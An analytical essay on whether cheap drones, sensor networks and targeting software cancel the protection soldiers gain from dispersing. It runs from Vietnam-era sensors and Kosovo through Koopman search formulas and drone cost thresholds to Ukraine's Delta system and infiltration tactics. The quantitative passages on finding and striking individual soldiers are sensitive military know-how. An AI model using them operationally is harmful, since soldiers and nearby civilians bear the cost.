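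The same sensors did well at Khe Sanh, a base in South Vietnam where US Marines were under siege in early 1968. Even the Marines, who disliked the barrier project, said the sensors tracked the attackers very effectively. There the Americans had to watch only the approaches to one base, and the enemy had to come to them. On the trail, the North Vietnamese could choose their routes and timing. They could also fight less in the south whenever supplies ran short, and Nalty argues that bombing supply lines could not succeed while they had that choice. The bombing hurt them more after the 1972 invasion committed them to large battles.

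### Weapons for massed armour

Soviet and American planners next turned to an easier target. After Vietnam, the United States faced Warsaw Pact armies that planned to attack western Europe in successive waves of armour. According to a speech published by the U.S. Department of War, NATO meant to withdraw in stages while wearing down the columns with short-range guided munitions. The speaker calls this "a losing strategy".

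Assault Breaker, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 1978, aimed to hit the later waves before they reached the front. An aircraft would use radar that detected moving vehicles to find a tank column. A ground station would pass the column's position to a missile battery and update the missile in flight. Above the column, the missile would release small munitions that each homed in on a tank. In a test in late 1982, five of these munitions hit five stationary tanks, according to a history of DARPA's projects by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The armed forces never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system, but it led to a radar aircraft and a long-range Army missile.

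Soviet theorists had a similar idea, the reconnaissance-strike complex, an early version of today's systems. Zagorodnyuk (2026) writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that they expected such systems to give the first armies to adopt them an advantage of more than ten to one. The Soviet Union never achieved it.

Both projects were suited to attacking massed armour. A tank column is large and metal, moves along predictable routes, and is worth an expensive missile. Two soldiers in a hole have none of these qualities, so even a perfect Assault Breaker would have done little against scattered infantry.

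The 1991 Gulf War seemed to show that the new sensors and guided weapons worked. According to the Dupuy Institute's *U.S. Army Releases New Iraq War History*, a page of collected articles, believers in a revolution in military affairs treated the lopsided victory as proof. Trevor Dupuy credited both air power and the superior fighting quality of the American forces. Iraq's exposed tanks were easy to find, but its Scud missile launchers, which moved and hid, were much harder to catch.

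### Kosovo, 1999

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force Serbian troops and police out of Kosovo. The Serbs scattered their vehicles and hid them in woods, barns and villages. NATO's pilots usually stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire. Clouds covered more than half the sky over 70 per cent of the time, according to the Pentagon's report to Congress on the war.

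At the end of the Kosovo war, the Pentagon announced an estimate of how much Serbian equipment the bombing had destroyed. A NATO review in September gave lower figures. In May 2000, Newsweek reported much lower ones from Air Force investigators who had searched Kosovo for wrecks.

| | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO review, September 1999 | Investigators' findings, reported by Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
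| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery pieces and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

The last two columns measure different things. NATO counted hits supported by evidence such as cockpit video, satellite pictures and witnesses, whether or not a wreck remained. The investigators' lower figures leave out anything the Serbs repaired or towed away. The true losses probably lie somewhere in the wide range between the two, but even by NATO's figures, the Serbian army still had hundreds of armoured vehicles when it withdrew in June.

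Decoys account for part of the exaggeration. Serbian troops used wood, plastic and canvas to build dummy tanks and guns that looked convincing from three miles up. Pilots reported hitting 181 tanks. NATO's reviewers rejected some of these reports because the target was a decoy, but they rejected more because they found no evidence of a hit or because two pilots had hit the same tank.

NATO had no army ready to invade, so the Serbs never had to mass their armour against one. Small groups of soldiers and police could still drive Kosovo's Albanians from their homes. Dispersion therefore protected the Serbian force and still let it do what its government wanted. Yugoslavia eventually gave in, but for other reasons.

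### Afghanistan, 2001–02

Stephen Biddle's *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (2002) examines the American campaign against the Taliban. In the first weeks of the campaign, Taliban troops held exposed positions on ridges, where American special forces could spot them from kilometres away and call in guided bombs. The Taliban and their al-Qaeda allies soon learned to spread out, dig in and camouflage their positions.

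Operation Anaconda, an attack on al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in March 2002, was a hard test for the sensors, but the Americans turned every surveillance system they had available on an area of about ten kilometres by ten. Biddle reports that, before their infantry made contact, they had found fewer than half of the enemy positions they eventually identified. Most of the fire on the American troops came from defenders they had not known about. The true share found in advance may have been lower, since the count leaves out any positions that were never discovered.

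Guided bombs did not always kill the defenders they were aimed at. Biddle describes a dug-in command post that had five bomb craters around it, but whose occupants fought on until infantry overran them.

The terrain and the defenders' preparations are the more likely causes of this failure. The size of the search area cannot explain it, although the area in Laos was large enough to explain the failure there. The valley was full of rocks and caves, the fighters had had time to dig, and a man sitting still under a ledge is hard for a radar or camera to detect. Anaconda is therefore good evidence that hidden, stationary troops can survive a thorough search with the technology of 2002, but it provides much less evidence about troops who have to move.

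### Which limits have loosened?

Westmoreland's prediction had not come true when its ten years ended in 1979, but that doesn't prove he was wrong about the eventual result. The foreword to Nalty's history warns that what fails on one battlefield may succeed years later on another.

The shortage of guided munitions has eased the most. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues that precision weapons used to be scarce and expensive, so Western armies planned around small numbers of sophisticated ones. He reports that Ukraine made and used four million drones in 2025, most of them small FPV drones. Drones in these numbers remove the shortage that was the main reason Assault Breaker would have spared scattered infantry.

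Cheap drones also fill many of the gaps in coverage near the front. Igloo White's analysts had to infer from vibrations that a truck was there, whereas a drone pilot can see and follow it. NATO kept its pilots high over Kosovo because it did not want to lose them, but an army can risk losing a small drone by sending it low enough to tell a tank from a wooden decoy. Watching a whole country is still much harder than watching a strip along the front, because small drones have limited range and someone has to launch them, replace them and stay in contact with them.

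Links between sensors and weapons are also faster now, though delay was not the worst problem in Laos, where the surveillance centre could locate a convoy within minutes. Today's image-recognition software could help most with Sturdevant's other requirement, enough people and machines to sort the signals from a dense network. Faster processing does not help if the link fails, and an enemy can jam a drone's radio more easily than he could stop the aircraft that relayed signals from high above the jungle.

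Other limits have changed less. An ordinary camera still cannot see through a thick forest canopy or into a cave, however many drones carry one. Decoys still work, although wasting a cheap drone on one costs an army less than wasting a guided bomb. Garnier and Néron-Bancel note that new technology also improves camouflage, deception and ways to disrupt sensors.

People can also misread what sensors show them. Israel had one of the most advanced surveillance systems in the world around Gaza in October 2023, and Hamas still surprised it. Garnier and Néron-Bancel blame a lack of imagination rather than a lack of data. That kind of error matters more for predicting an attack than for killing a soldier a drone pilot can already see. Better sensing may therefore make individual soldiers much easier to hit well before it lets a commander understand what a scattered army is about to do.

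## How could sensing and cheap precision strike defeat dispersion?

Sensing and cheap guided munitions can defeat dispersion when an enemy finds individual soldiers quickly and has enough munitions to use one on each. A shell wastes most of its effect on the empty ground between scattered men, but a guided drone flies directly to a man, so the empty ground protects him only until the enemy finds him. A few simple formulas show how much protection remains and what an enemy needs to remove it.

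### From shells to guided munitions

Weapons engineers rate a shell by its lethal area. Zecevic, Catovic and Terzic (2008) give an American definition, which divides the expected number of casualties by the density of people in the target area. Turned round, it gives the basic rule of area fire:

expected casualties per shell = troop density × lethal area

Lethal area also depends on the target, because men in a trench are much harder to hit with fragments than men standing in a field. British researchers in the Second World War worked out a separate lethal area for each combination of shell and target, according to the website *British Artillery in World War 2*.

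Suppose 100 soldiers are scattered over one square kilometre, and shells with a lethal area of 600 square metres land among them at random. Each shell causes 0.06 casualties on average, so the enemy needs about 17 shells per casualty. If the same soldiers spread out over ten square kilometres, each shell causes 0.006 casualties and the enemy needs about 167. HERO used a similar lethal area for its 105 mm howitzer. Andrews and Jaansalu, in *A First Order Method for Estimating Lethal Areas for Fragmenting Munitions*, calculated a lethal radius of 10.6 metres for a 105 mm shell, or about 350 square metres, which would make the shelling less effective in both cases. With either figure, spreading the soldiers over ten times the area means the enemy needs ten times as many shells per casualty.

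The rule for a guided munition that attacks one person is different:

expected casualties per munition = chance of hitting a target already found

Density no longer affects how many munitions the enemy needs per casualty. If one drone in ten hits, the enemy uses ten drones per casualty whether the soldiers occupy one square kilometre or ten. Ten drones are a small improvement on the 17 shells needed for the smaller area and a large improvement on the 167 needed for the larger one, so guided munitions gain most against the most dispersed troops.

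The British engineer Frederick Lanchester put a similar contrast into equations in 1916. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a version for unaimed fire in which

losses per hour = r × R × G / A

Here R is the number of guns, r the effectiveness of each, G the number of soldiers under fire and A the area they occupy. Doubling the area halves the losses. For aimed fire the equation shrinks to

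losses per hour = r × R

where r is now the number of targets each weapon destroys in an hour. The area no longer matters.

Aimed fire also makes splitting a force more harmful. In MacKay's example, a force has twice as many soldiers as its enemy, but each is only a third as effective. It wins if it fights together. If the enemy can fight the two halves one after the other, it destroys both and keeps nearly 60 per cent of its own strength. A scattered army that comes under aimed fire may therefore lose the protection of its spacing and still have weaker mutual support. MacKay suggests that defenders shoot from dispersed, disguised positions, perhaps just inside a wood, so that the enemy can reply only with unaimed fire. He warns that they must be able to regroup quickly if the enemy becomes able to aim.

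Lanchester's equations are more useful for reasoning about combat than for predicting its results. MacKay reports that they fit the records of battles such as Kursk rather poorly. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, a report for the Hudson Institute, objects that they take little account of terrain, suppression or the difficulty of finding targets. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, argues that they do not suit drones because they assume a continuous stream of fire. He treats drone attacks as salvos, like those of the anti-ship missiles that the naval officer Wayne Hughes modelled. In Hughes's model, a weaker but scattered fleet can destroy a stronger one if its missiles arrive first and overwhelm the defences.

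Like the US Army's manual, Davis recommends that armies mass only briefly, and only after they have suppressed the enemy's drones. He argues that a large formation attracts more sensors and more fire. This can be true even if spreading out further doesn't protect a soldier whom a drone has already found.

### How long the search takes

The missing part of Lanchester's account is the search. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed a theory of it for naval warfare in the Second World War, and Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*, set out material that had earlier appeared in a confidential report. His formula for a random search is

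P = 1 − exp(−wvt/A)

- P is the chance that the searcher finds a particular target at least once.
- w is the sweep width, a measure of how well the sensor detects that kind of target.
- v is the searcher's speed and t is how long the search lasts.
- A is the area that contains the target.

*Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* (Forrest, 1987), a set of teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, explains where these quantities come from. To get the sweep width, an analyst plots the chance of detection against the distance at which the searcher passes the target, and measures the area under the curve. Suppose a drone spots every soldier within 25 metres of its path on either side, and half of those between 25 and 75 metres away. Its sweep width is 100 metres, because it finds as many people as a perfect sensor would find in a strip 100 metres wide. Rescue services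 use the same measure, and *Modelling Maritime SAR Effective Sweep Widths for Helicopters in VDM* (2023) applies it to helicopters looking for people at sea.

The formula comes from dividing the flight into many short legs. On a leg of length l, the chance of finding a randomly placed target is wl/A. The chance of missing it on every leg is the product of the chances of missing it on each, which is close to exp(−wvt/A) when the legs are many and short. Each further hour adds less than the one before because a random search keeps crossing ground it has already covered.

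A drone looking for the 100 soldiers might have a sweep width of 0.1 kilometres and fly at 40 kilometres an hour, so it would sweep four square kilometres an hour. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Area (sq km) | Drones | Sweep width of each | Chance of finding a given soldier in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 m | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 m | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 m | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 m | 0.33 |

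Spreading out over ten times the area cuts the chance of detection by two-thirds, but nine more drones restore it to its original level. This favours the attacker, who needs only more cheap aircraft and people to fly them, while the defender has to supply and command a force spread over ten times the area. Concealment reduces a different term in the formula, the sweep width. If the soldiers hide well enough to cut it to ten metres, the ten drones do no better than one drone did before.

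Defenders are also more likely to be found the longer a search lasts. One drone searching the larger area for ten hours has the same 0.98 chance of finding a given soldier as ten drones searching it for one hour. This reasoning underlies the "dispersion paradox".

An enemy can do better than random search. Forrest also describes a "ladder" search, in which the searcher flies neat parallel strips over a stationary target. Our drone would then find 40 per cent of the soldiers on ten square kilometres in an hour instead of 33 per cent, and all of them on one square kilometre in 15 minutes. A more serious weakness is that the formula treats each pass as a fresh chance to find a soldier. A man in a cellar is as invisible on the tenth pass as on the first, so repeated passes gain the enemy little until he comes out. The sweep width is larger for moving troops, and the drone may pass over them more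 than once.

The enemy also needs weapons to hit the soldiers he finds. At the start of its search, the single drone finds a soldier about every 9 seconds if the force is spread over one square kilometre, and every 90 seconds if it is spread over ten. If the enemy can make only ten attacks an hour, he finds more soldiers than he can attack in either case, so losses are the same. Further spacing begins to help only when the soldiers cover more than 40 square kilometres, because the drone then finds fewer than ten an hour. If the enemy instead has a munition for every soldier he finds, spreading from one square kilometre to ten helps a great deal against one drone but very little against ten. Guided weapons therefore cancel the benefit of spacing only if the enemy also has enough sensors to make the search short.

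### What software adds

People still do much of this work. In April 2026, Zagorodnyuk judged fully autonomous weapons immature and wrote that "much of the 'intelligence' behind drone warfare is still human". Kasapoğlu reached a similar view a few months later. Yet according to Molloy's paper for the Australian Army's research centre, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, drones already cause about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and supply 86 per cent of Ukrainian commanders' targeting data.

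Aerial footage helps find targets only if it is examined, and software can do some of that work. Delta, the Ukrainian forces' main digital map and command system, carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. Its built-in Avengers software automatically marks enemy objects in these streams. In autumn 2025, the ministry's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* put the software's accuracy at about 70 per cent for unique pieces of equipment, with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds.

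That result is useful against vehicles, but it is limited evidence about scattered infantry. The ministry did not define accuracy, which could mean the share of vehicles found or the share of alerts that were right. A crouching man is a far smaller target than a truck, and detection at night was still in development. Kasapoğlu also describes how Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage that confuse models trained on older pictures, so Ukraine keeps adding new pictures. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, reports that Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 for access to the database, which covers millions of objects.

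Software can also link separate sightings into a track, so that the next drone goes to where the target should be instead of searching again. The ministry reported that updates had greatly reduced repeated alerts on static objects, which is a simple form of this linking. People are harder to track, because a camera may not show whether two soldiers leaving a wood are the same two who entered it an hour earlier. The ministry gave no figure for how long Delta can track a moving object.

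Combining reports from different sensors may weaken the protection of dispersion more than either of these. Delta brings together drone video, intercepted signals, acoustic sensors, satellite pictures and soldiers' own reports. One such report can undo the effect of spreading out by shrinking the area a drone has to search. If an intercepted radio call narrows the search from ten square kilometres to half a square kilometre, the drone in the example has an 86 per cent chance of finding the soldier within 15 minutes, compared with about 10 per cent without the intercept.

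Ukrainian forces use Delta very widely. Zagorodnyuk traces it to Ukrainian volunteers and military technologists who began adapting American ideas about networked warfare in 2014. Janes reported that in August 2025 the defence minister ordered its use at every level of the armed forces and credited it with helping to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. By June 2026 units were logging more than 6,600 confirmed hits a day, and troops were adding over eight million objects to Delta's map each month. The rise in the daily figure does not measure Delta's contribution, because Ukraine was flying many more drones, the 2026 figure includes shelters and enemy drones, and a bonus scheme gives units points for the hits they record.

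There is better evidence that Delta saves time. Zagorodnyuk puts the interval between detection and attack at minutes, and sometimes seconds. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for Ifri, reports intervals of less than five minutes and attributes them to satellite communications. In Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainians using Delta notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes in roughly half a day. Kasapoğlu notes that the attacking force had moved as though drones could not see most of it, so the exercise is a poor test of troops who scatter and hide.

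Terminal guidance improves the chance of hitting a target that a pilot has already chosen. Kostiuk and colleagues describe small add-on computers with cameras that take over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or a hill often cuts the radio link. Basic versions follow a patch of contrast in the picture and need no training. More advanced ones recognise types of object, which helps them stay on the right target amid clutter. Technicians must tune each system to a particular airframe, and crews cannot move it to another in the field.

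Ukrainian units use terminal guidance at the front, but neither Kostiuk and colleagues nor Kasapoğlu gives a hit rate for it. A simpler alternative is a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone and cannot be jammed. Davis points out that most machine-learning analysis still happens at ground stations because a small drone cannot power a large processor for long. Steering towards one object takes much less computing than searching a landscape, so terminal guidance spread before onboard target search. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described one exception, the Russian V2U, as a strike drone that appears to pick its own targets with an onboard computer.

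The ten drones in the example also need ten pilots unless software shares the work. The Ukrainian company Swarmer sells a program that turns an operator's objective into routes and tasks for several aircraft, and has trained it on data from more than 82,000 combat missions. Kostiuk and colleagues report that units using it usually fly three to eight drones at once. They call such swarms experimental and found frontline soldiers cautious about them, because the aircraft cost more, need reliable communications and can overload the network. Military theorists imagine swarms of hundreds, but in the search formula even eight drones would raise the chance of finding a soldier on ten square kilometres from 0.33 to 0.96.

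### Where the search still breaks down

Koopman's formula assumes that the searcher loses no time on false alarms. Any detector needs a threshold, and lowering it to miss fewer real targets also lets through more noise, as the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Detection Theory* explains for radar.

Dispersion increases the number of false alerts the enemy has to check for each soldier it finds. Suppose detection software searches ten square kilometres as 100,000 squares, each ten metres across, and 100 soldiers are each in a different square. If the software detects 70 per cent of the soldiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the empty squares, it produces 70 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so an analyst has to check about 15 alerts to find one soldier. If the soldiers crowd into one square kilometre, the same software produces 70 correct alerts and only 99 false ones there, and the analyst has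 to check between two and three alerts per soldier. A second look from another angle or with a heat camera removes many false alerts, but repeated looks with the same camera may not help, because a warm tree stump can trigger a false alert every time.

Bandwidth limits how much drone footage can be shared. Ukraine's network depends heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Kostiuk and colleagues report that the country had as many as 200,000 terminals by October 2025. SpaceX's decisions about coverage can therefore affect the whole front. Trees can block the signal, and Russian forces have hunted the terminals with artillery and loitering munitions. Russia has also relied on Starlink, and according to Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine managed to restrict Russian use of it on long-range drones in February 2026.

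Guided munitions can also lose their precision. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. A force that had stopped dispersing because its enemy had Excalibur would have acted too soon. Precision can return just as quickly, as it did when fibre-optic drones made much of the existing jamming useless.

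Davis thinks a fully transparent battlefield is unlikely, because bad weather, jamming and deception will continue to interfere with sensors. Fog reduces the sweep width, and strong wind can ground small drones. Defenders can also shoot drones down. If they shoot down the drone in the example after 20 minutes, its chance of finding a given soldier on ten square kilometres falls from 33 per cent to about 12. Both sides now use interceptor drones and also attack the pilots, whom Kasapoğlu lists among the targets that Russian forces look for first.

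None of these limits fully restores the protection that distance once gave. They all reduce the number of useful searches or strikes the enemy can make, but he can respond by sending more drones. How many he is willing to send after one soldier depends on cost.

### When is one soldier worth one drone?

An attack makes sense for the enemy if

chance of a hit × value of removing the soldier > cost of the drone

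A soldier is worth attacking when removing him is worth more than the cost of using a drone divided by its chance of hitting. That cost includes the pilot's time and the other targets the drone could have hit. If a drone costs $1,000, an assumed figure, and one in ten hits, the threshold is $10,000. Terminal guidance that raised the hit rate to three in ten at the same price would lower the threshold to about $3,300.

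Older guided weapons failed this test by a wide margin. Davis calculates that one Javelin, the US Army's anti-tank missile, costs as much as 130 FPV drones. Even if every missile hit and only one drone in ten did, a Javelin hit would cost 13 times as much as a drone hit. At that price, an army would rarely fire a Javelin at a lone rifleman, even when the crew could see him clearly.

Ukrainian crews now routinely use drones against individual soldiers. Over the year to mid-2026, Delta collected 820,000 reports on engagement results, of which almost 240,000 concerned enemy personnel. In two months of autumn 2025, personnel made up a quarter of the targets the ministry counted as destroyed or damaged. These are one side's figures, and a report on personnel may cover more than one person, but they still show that crews attack people on foot as ordinary targets, not only when no vehicle is in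 sight.

Drone supply explains much of this. Molloy reports that Ukraine's forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Even when drones are plentiful nationally, a particular trench may be short of them. A crew with three drones left for the night may let one man pass and wait for a truck, because a drone used on him can't be used on a better target later.

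A soldier's value also depends on what he is doing. Zagorodnyuk describes Russian assault groups, often only a handful of men, that use dispersion and concealment to advance a little at a time. Each man is a large part of the attack. Where the defenders have few infantry to stop him on the ground, it can be worth sending drone after drone until one hits.

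## How did the front line in Ukraine thin out, and can such forces still attack?

Drones pushed soldiers in Ukraine out of open trenches and into small hidden posts, and a shortage of Ukrainian infantry left wide gaps between the posts. Both armies still attack, usually by sending two to four men at a time through the gaps. These attacks can take ground, but slowly. One of Ukraine's largest successes of 2026 took months to prepare and advanced 10 to 15 kilometres.

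### From armoured columns to hidden posts

Russia invaded in February 2022 with long columns of tanks and tried to seize important airbases. Kirichenko's *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (2025) compares this opening to Soviet operations of the late twentieth century. After the front settled, infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft fought what one Ukrainian officer remembers as "a typical war, like you read about in books". He and several other soldiers describe the years since in DW's *How Ukraine's war effort against Russia has evolved* (2026).

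Soldiers could still move near the enemy in 2023. Oleksandr Kashaba, who commanded a machine-gun platoon, worked less than 1.5 kilometres from Russian positions during that summer's counteroffensive. He crossed long stretches of open ground and used an armoured vehicle to bring up ammunition and replacements. He told DW that almost none of this would be possible now. Ukraine was already using small Chinese quadcopters widely, first to scout and then to drop explosives. That summer, both sides began flying large numbers of one-way attack drones.

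Russian forces began hunting infantry with FPV drones on a large scale at Chasiv Yar, a town in the Donetsk region, in January 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The best job in the world* (2024). Ukrainians disagree about why these drones spread so quickly. Vladyslav Urubkov, whose foundation equips Ukrainian units, points to late deliveries of Western artillery shells that winter. Stanislav Kotcherha, deputy commander of a drone battalion, gives more weight to the drones' low cost and efficiency. His account better explains Russia's use of them, since Russia had more artillery than Ukraine and adopted the drones at the same time.

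Open trenches became very dangerous. Maurin (2026), in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, compares two positions a few hundred metres apart that his volunteer platoon helped to hold near Pokrovsk in January 2025. One was an open trench 80 metres long and 30 wide. The first eight men were all out of action within a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. The other position was two camouflaged holes in the undergrowth, with three riflemen in each, and it held for ten days against the same Russian assault.

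The groups in the two positions were similar in size, so size does not explain the difference. Maurin credits camouflage and overhead cover, but he also notes that the Russians knew in advance where the trench was. Comparing only two positions cannot show how much each factor contributed.

Soldiers now normally hold the front from small hidden posts. The Institute for the Study of War's *Inside Ukraine's Kill Zone* quotes a Reuters account of teams of two or three soldiers in tiny dugouts, who mostly act as lookouts. They call in drones rather than shoot, because shooting could give away their position. In a two-man post, one soldier sleeps while the other keeps watch, the Kyiv Independent reported in 2025. Axe (2025), in *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones*, points out that infantry and drones have swapped roles, since drones used to find targets for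 the infantry.

### How many soldiers hold a kilometre?

Published estimates of troop density seem to show the front filling up and then almost emptying, but they count different people.

| Date | Soldiers per km of front | Who is counted | Length of front |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 121 | Two-thirds of one side's troops | 1,105 km |
| July 2024 | 429–643 | All of one side's troops | 700 km |
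| August 2025 | As few as 6 | Ukrainian infantry only | Some sectors |

For its 2022 estimate, the Dupuy Institute started with about 200,000 troops on each side and subtracted a third, which it guessed were in reserve or guarding places such as Kyiv. It took the length of the active front from the Ukrainian army. For 2024 it used 300,000 to 450,000 troops, subtracted none and counted a shorter active front. Applying the 2022 method to the 2024 totals gives between 181 and 271 soldiers per kilometre. This suggests that the armies became somewhat denser as they grew, but that much of the apparent increase in density comes from the change in method.

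The figure of six infantry per kilometre comes from the analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman, who had recently visited Ukraine. Axe notes that a battalion of several hundred soldiers would normally hold a kilometre. If all 700 kilometres of active front had only six infantry per kilometre, the total would be about 4,200, roughly 1 per cent of the troops in the 2024 estimate. An army can therefore have hundreds of soldiers per kilometre but almost nobody at the front edge. The rest fly drones, fire guns, drive supplies, wait in reserve or recover from their last turn at the front.

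Six soldiers per kilometre can form three posts of two, about 330 metres apart if evenly spaced, or two posts of three, 500 metres apart. They might see the whole gap between posts in daylight and open country, but at night, in fog or among trees they would have to rely on drones to watch it.

### The kill zone

The kill zone has grown severalfold since 2023, although there is no agreement on where it ends. United24 Media quotes the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, which estimated that the zone was five to ten kilometres deep in 2023–24 and perhaps 35 to 40 by 2025. Kotcherha measures the change by how close to the front crews can keep a tank. Early in the war a tank might stand three kilometres away, but since 2024 it has had to stay 10 to 15 kilometres back.

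Estimates of the kill zone's width in 2026 vary. Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, whose corps fights near Pokrovsk, put it at 20 to 25 kilometres on each side of the line in mid-2026 and expected it to reach 30 by December, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026). Reuters' *Taking you inside the 'kill zone' in Ukraine* describes a strip about 30 kilometres wide in total. Myre (2026), in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, gives 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) on both sides of the line.

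These figures may all be reasonable, because Lasiichuk was describing one of the most heavily contested sectors, while Reuters was describing the whole 1,200-kilometre front. The danger also fades gradually with distance, so a driver, a drone pilot and a general may each put the edge of the zone in a different place. Beyond the zone, Ukrainian drones in Lasiichuk's sector hit command posts and supply routes as far as 100 kilometres from the front.

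Soldiers in covered holes can keep still, but the people who bring them food, replace them or evacuate the wounded have to move. In 2023, Kashaba's wounded travelled about four kilometres in an armoured vehicle to reach an evacuation team. A paramedic told DW that wounded soldiers used to arrive within a few hours and now take days. Doctors advise soldiers by video link and send medicine by drone, and ground robots bring out some of the wounded.

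Replacing the soldiers at a post is just as hard. Two soldiers told the Kyiv Independent that two weeks in a position was already considered a long stay in 2024. They entered the line in the Zaporizhzhia region in May 2025, expecting to stay no more than a month, and remained for 165 days.

A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline describes an infantryman with the call sign Kenya who spent 225 days in a foxhole near Kostiantynivka. His commanders tried five times to replace him, but nobody could reach him. When he left, his muscles were so weak that he could barely walk, and he took two days to cover 11 kilometres while avoiding mines and hiding from drones. The Irish Times' *Ukrainian soldier's year in a frontline foxhole* (2026) describes a soldier at Chasiv Yar who stayed in one dugout for 346 days.

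Stays this long are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, in which an enemy finds and kills each soldier wherever he is. They also suggest that staying hidden is much easier than getting in or out, as the search formula predicts. But reporters can interview only the soldiers who came out, so these accounts do not show how often soldiers survive.

### How attacks work now

Russian infantry used to ride most of the way to an attack. Lasiichuk recalls that an infantry fighting vehicle could bring 20 to 30 soldiers close to Ukrainian positions, but it is now a fairly easy target. The Russians he faces now walk in groups of two or three, along riverbeds and through woods, and take advantage of weather that keeps Ukrainian drones away. A Ukrainian commander at Kostiantynivka told DW that some Russians had slipped into the city from the surrounding forests under cover of fog.

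Infiltration begins with many small probes along the front. In the Kyiv Independent's *Counterattacking through the kill zone, Ukrainian troops brace for new Russian offensives* (2026), a Ukrainian drone pilot compares them to water looking for weak spots. When two soldiers get through, they occupy a cellar or an abandoned trench, and others gradually join them. The commander at Kostiantynivka expected the Russians to concentrate their pressure on one section after such probing.

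This is one answer to General Beagle's question about how scattered forces can reunite for an attack. The attackers assemble a few at a time at their destination, behind or among the defenders, and never form up in the open, where a single strike could hit them all. The method is slow, and the first men to arrive may have to wait for days with only the supplies they carried.

Soldiers can cross the same ground faster on motorcycles. LRT's *Inside Ukraine's kill zone* describes Russian groups of two or three moving on motorcycles and quad bikes as well as on foot. A rider at 60 kilometres an hour crosses ten kilometres in ten minutes, while a man on foot who keeps stopping to hide may need days. The rider is much easier to see and hear, so he hopes to get across before a drone crew can react. Milwaukee Independent describes such charges across open fields, supported by Russian drones, with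 shells landing around the riders.

A fast, massed Russian attack near Lyman failed in 2026. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps says it defeated the assault in four hours and destroyed 84 motorcycles, 11 armoured troop carriers and three tanks, according to United24 Media. The corps's commander, Andriy Biletsky, said his troops spent six weeks watching the Russians prepare. The loss figures come only from the Ukrainian side, but the long warning is plausible, because an attack with that many vehicles needs fuel, crews and assembly areas that are much harder to hide than a small group's preparations.

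Russia often drops glide bombs before sending in infiltrators. A glide bomb is an ordinary aircraft bomb with added wings and a guidance kit, which a pilot can release tens of kilometres from the target. Axe (2026), in *Glide bomb then infiltrate. This is Russia’s new way of war*, argues that glide bombs and infiltrators have replaced artillery and tanks in Russian attacks. The bombs suit targets that Russia can locate in advance, such as a trench or a house occupied by soldiers. A bomb that brings down the house can kill people in its cellar whom no drone has seen. Maurin warns that even a trench leading to an underground shelter reveals the shelter's entrance as a target for glide bombs.

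Spacing still helps against this weapon. A large bomb might destroy a two-man post but would be unlikely to reach the next one 300 metres away, so each extra post requires another bomb. Russia is more likely to benefit from bombing where a few buildings offer the only good shelter, because defenders must then choose between known positions and open ground.

After weeks of infiltration, the two sides' positions are mixed together. The drone pilot interviewed by the Kyiv Independent recalled delivering supplies to Ukrainian infantry and then bombing Russians 20 metres away. Before his crew bombed a lone soldier who had been running between houses, their command checked with every Ukrainian unit nearby to make sure he was Russian. An infantryman who spent a month north of Huliaipole said that Russians seemed to come from everywhere and that it took him about a week to get his bearings.

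Mapmakers colour such ground grey to show that neither side firmly holds it. In January 2025 this contested zone was only one or two kilometres deep at Maurin's position, much shallower than the kill zone, but it was widening. A square kilometre on the map may contain no soldiers, or several from each army. Reports that give land gains and losses to a decimal place are therefore much less exact than they look.

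Drones do not always stop a soldier they have found. The Kyiv Independent watched Ukrainian pilots follow a lone Russian along a tree line too dense for their FPV drones to enter. He waited, ran to a trench and reached an old concrete pillbox, where he was safe for the moment. The pilots had seen every step, so in the terms of the last section the search had succeeded, but the chance of a hit was close to zero.

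### Ukraine's gains in February 2026

Ukraine showed in February 2026 that it could retake ground under these conditions. It took back 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days, according to *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn. The fighting was in the south, where Russia had advanced fastest at the end of 2025.

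Official totals were higher and covered longer periods. Kyiv Post reported that President Zelensky said on 20 February that Ukraine had freed 300 square kilometres, a figure the news agency AFP could not verify. Litnarovych and Frolova reported that Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, put the gains at about 400 square kilometres and eight settlements. By mid-March, the official claim was more than 480 square kilometres.

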